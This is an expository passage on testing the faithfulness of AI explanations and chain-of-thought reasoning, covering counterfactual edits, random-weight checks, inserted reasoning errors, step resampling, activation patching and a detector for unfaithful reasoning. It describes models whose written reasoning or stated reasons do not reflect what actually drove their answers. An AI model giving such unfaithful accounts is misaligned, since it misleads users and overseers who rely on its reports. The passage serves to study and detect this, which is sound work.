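Hatherley and colleagues give an example that suggests how to test whether an explanation is faithful. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. Although a tight budget may justify the decision, the manager would still reject the proposal if the money turned up.

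An explanation similarly implies what would happen if the facts were different. A tester can therefore change the feature that supposedly mattered and see whether the prediction changes as implied. The tester should also change features the explanation leaves out and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing only race in the bail records would have exposed the misleading explanations whenever the prediction changed. Scoring fidelity on ordinary records might never expose them, because features that usually occur together still do in those records.

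Another check is to run the explanation method on an untrained network with random weights. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If a heat map looks much the same before and after training, it can't show what the network learned.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes testing a model's written reasoning by inserting errors to see whether they affect what follows. If a tester changes a step to say that 6 × 7 is 48, and the model still reaches the answer it would have reached with 42, the answer didn't depend on that written step.

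Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how important each reasoning step was without altering it. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference to how often it reached its original answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in a point's position, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

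Language models that tried to pick out the important steps in the reasoning did only moderately well, so how a step reads is a poor guide to how much it matters. Sometimes hardly any step mattered. When a small model reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were already more likely than not to end in the correct answer before it had written the first step. The researchers mainly used mathematics problems and models of up to eight billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

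Testers with access to a network's internal activity can intervene there as well. When Claude answered that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, Anthropic's researchers found signs of an intermediate step about Texas. They replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used that step. But such work took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a model's reasoning can run to thousands of words. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They turn the internal activity behind each piece of reasoning into words and train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from those descriptions.

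Each of these tests can show that an explanation is false, but passing a test supports the explanation only for the kinds of change the testers tried. That may be enough for a narrow claim. For example, a bank that says it refused an application because of a low balance can raise the balance in a copy of the application, change nothing else and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the bank gave the customer the wrong reason.
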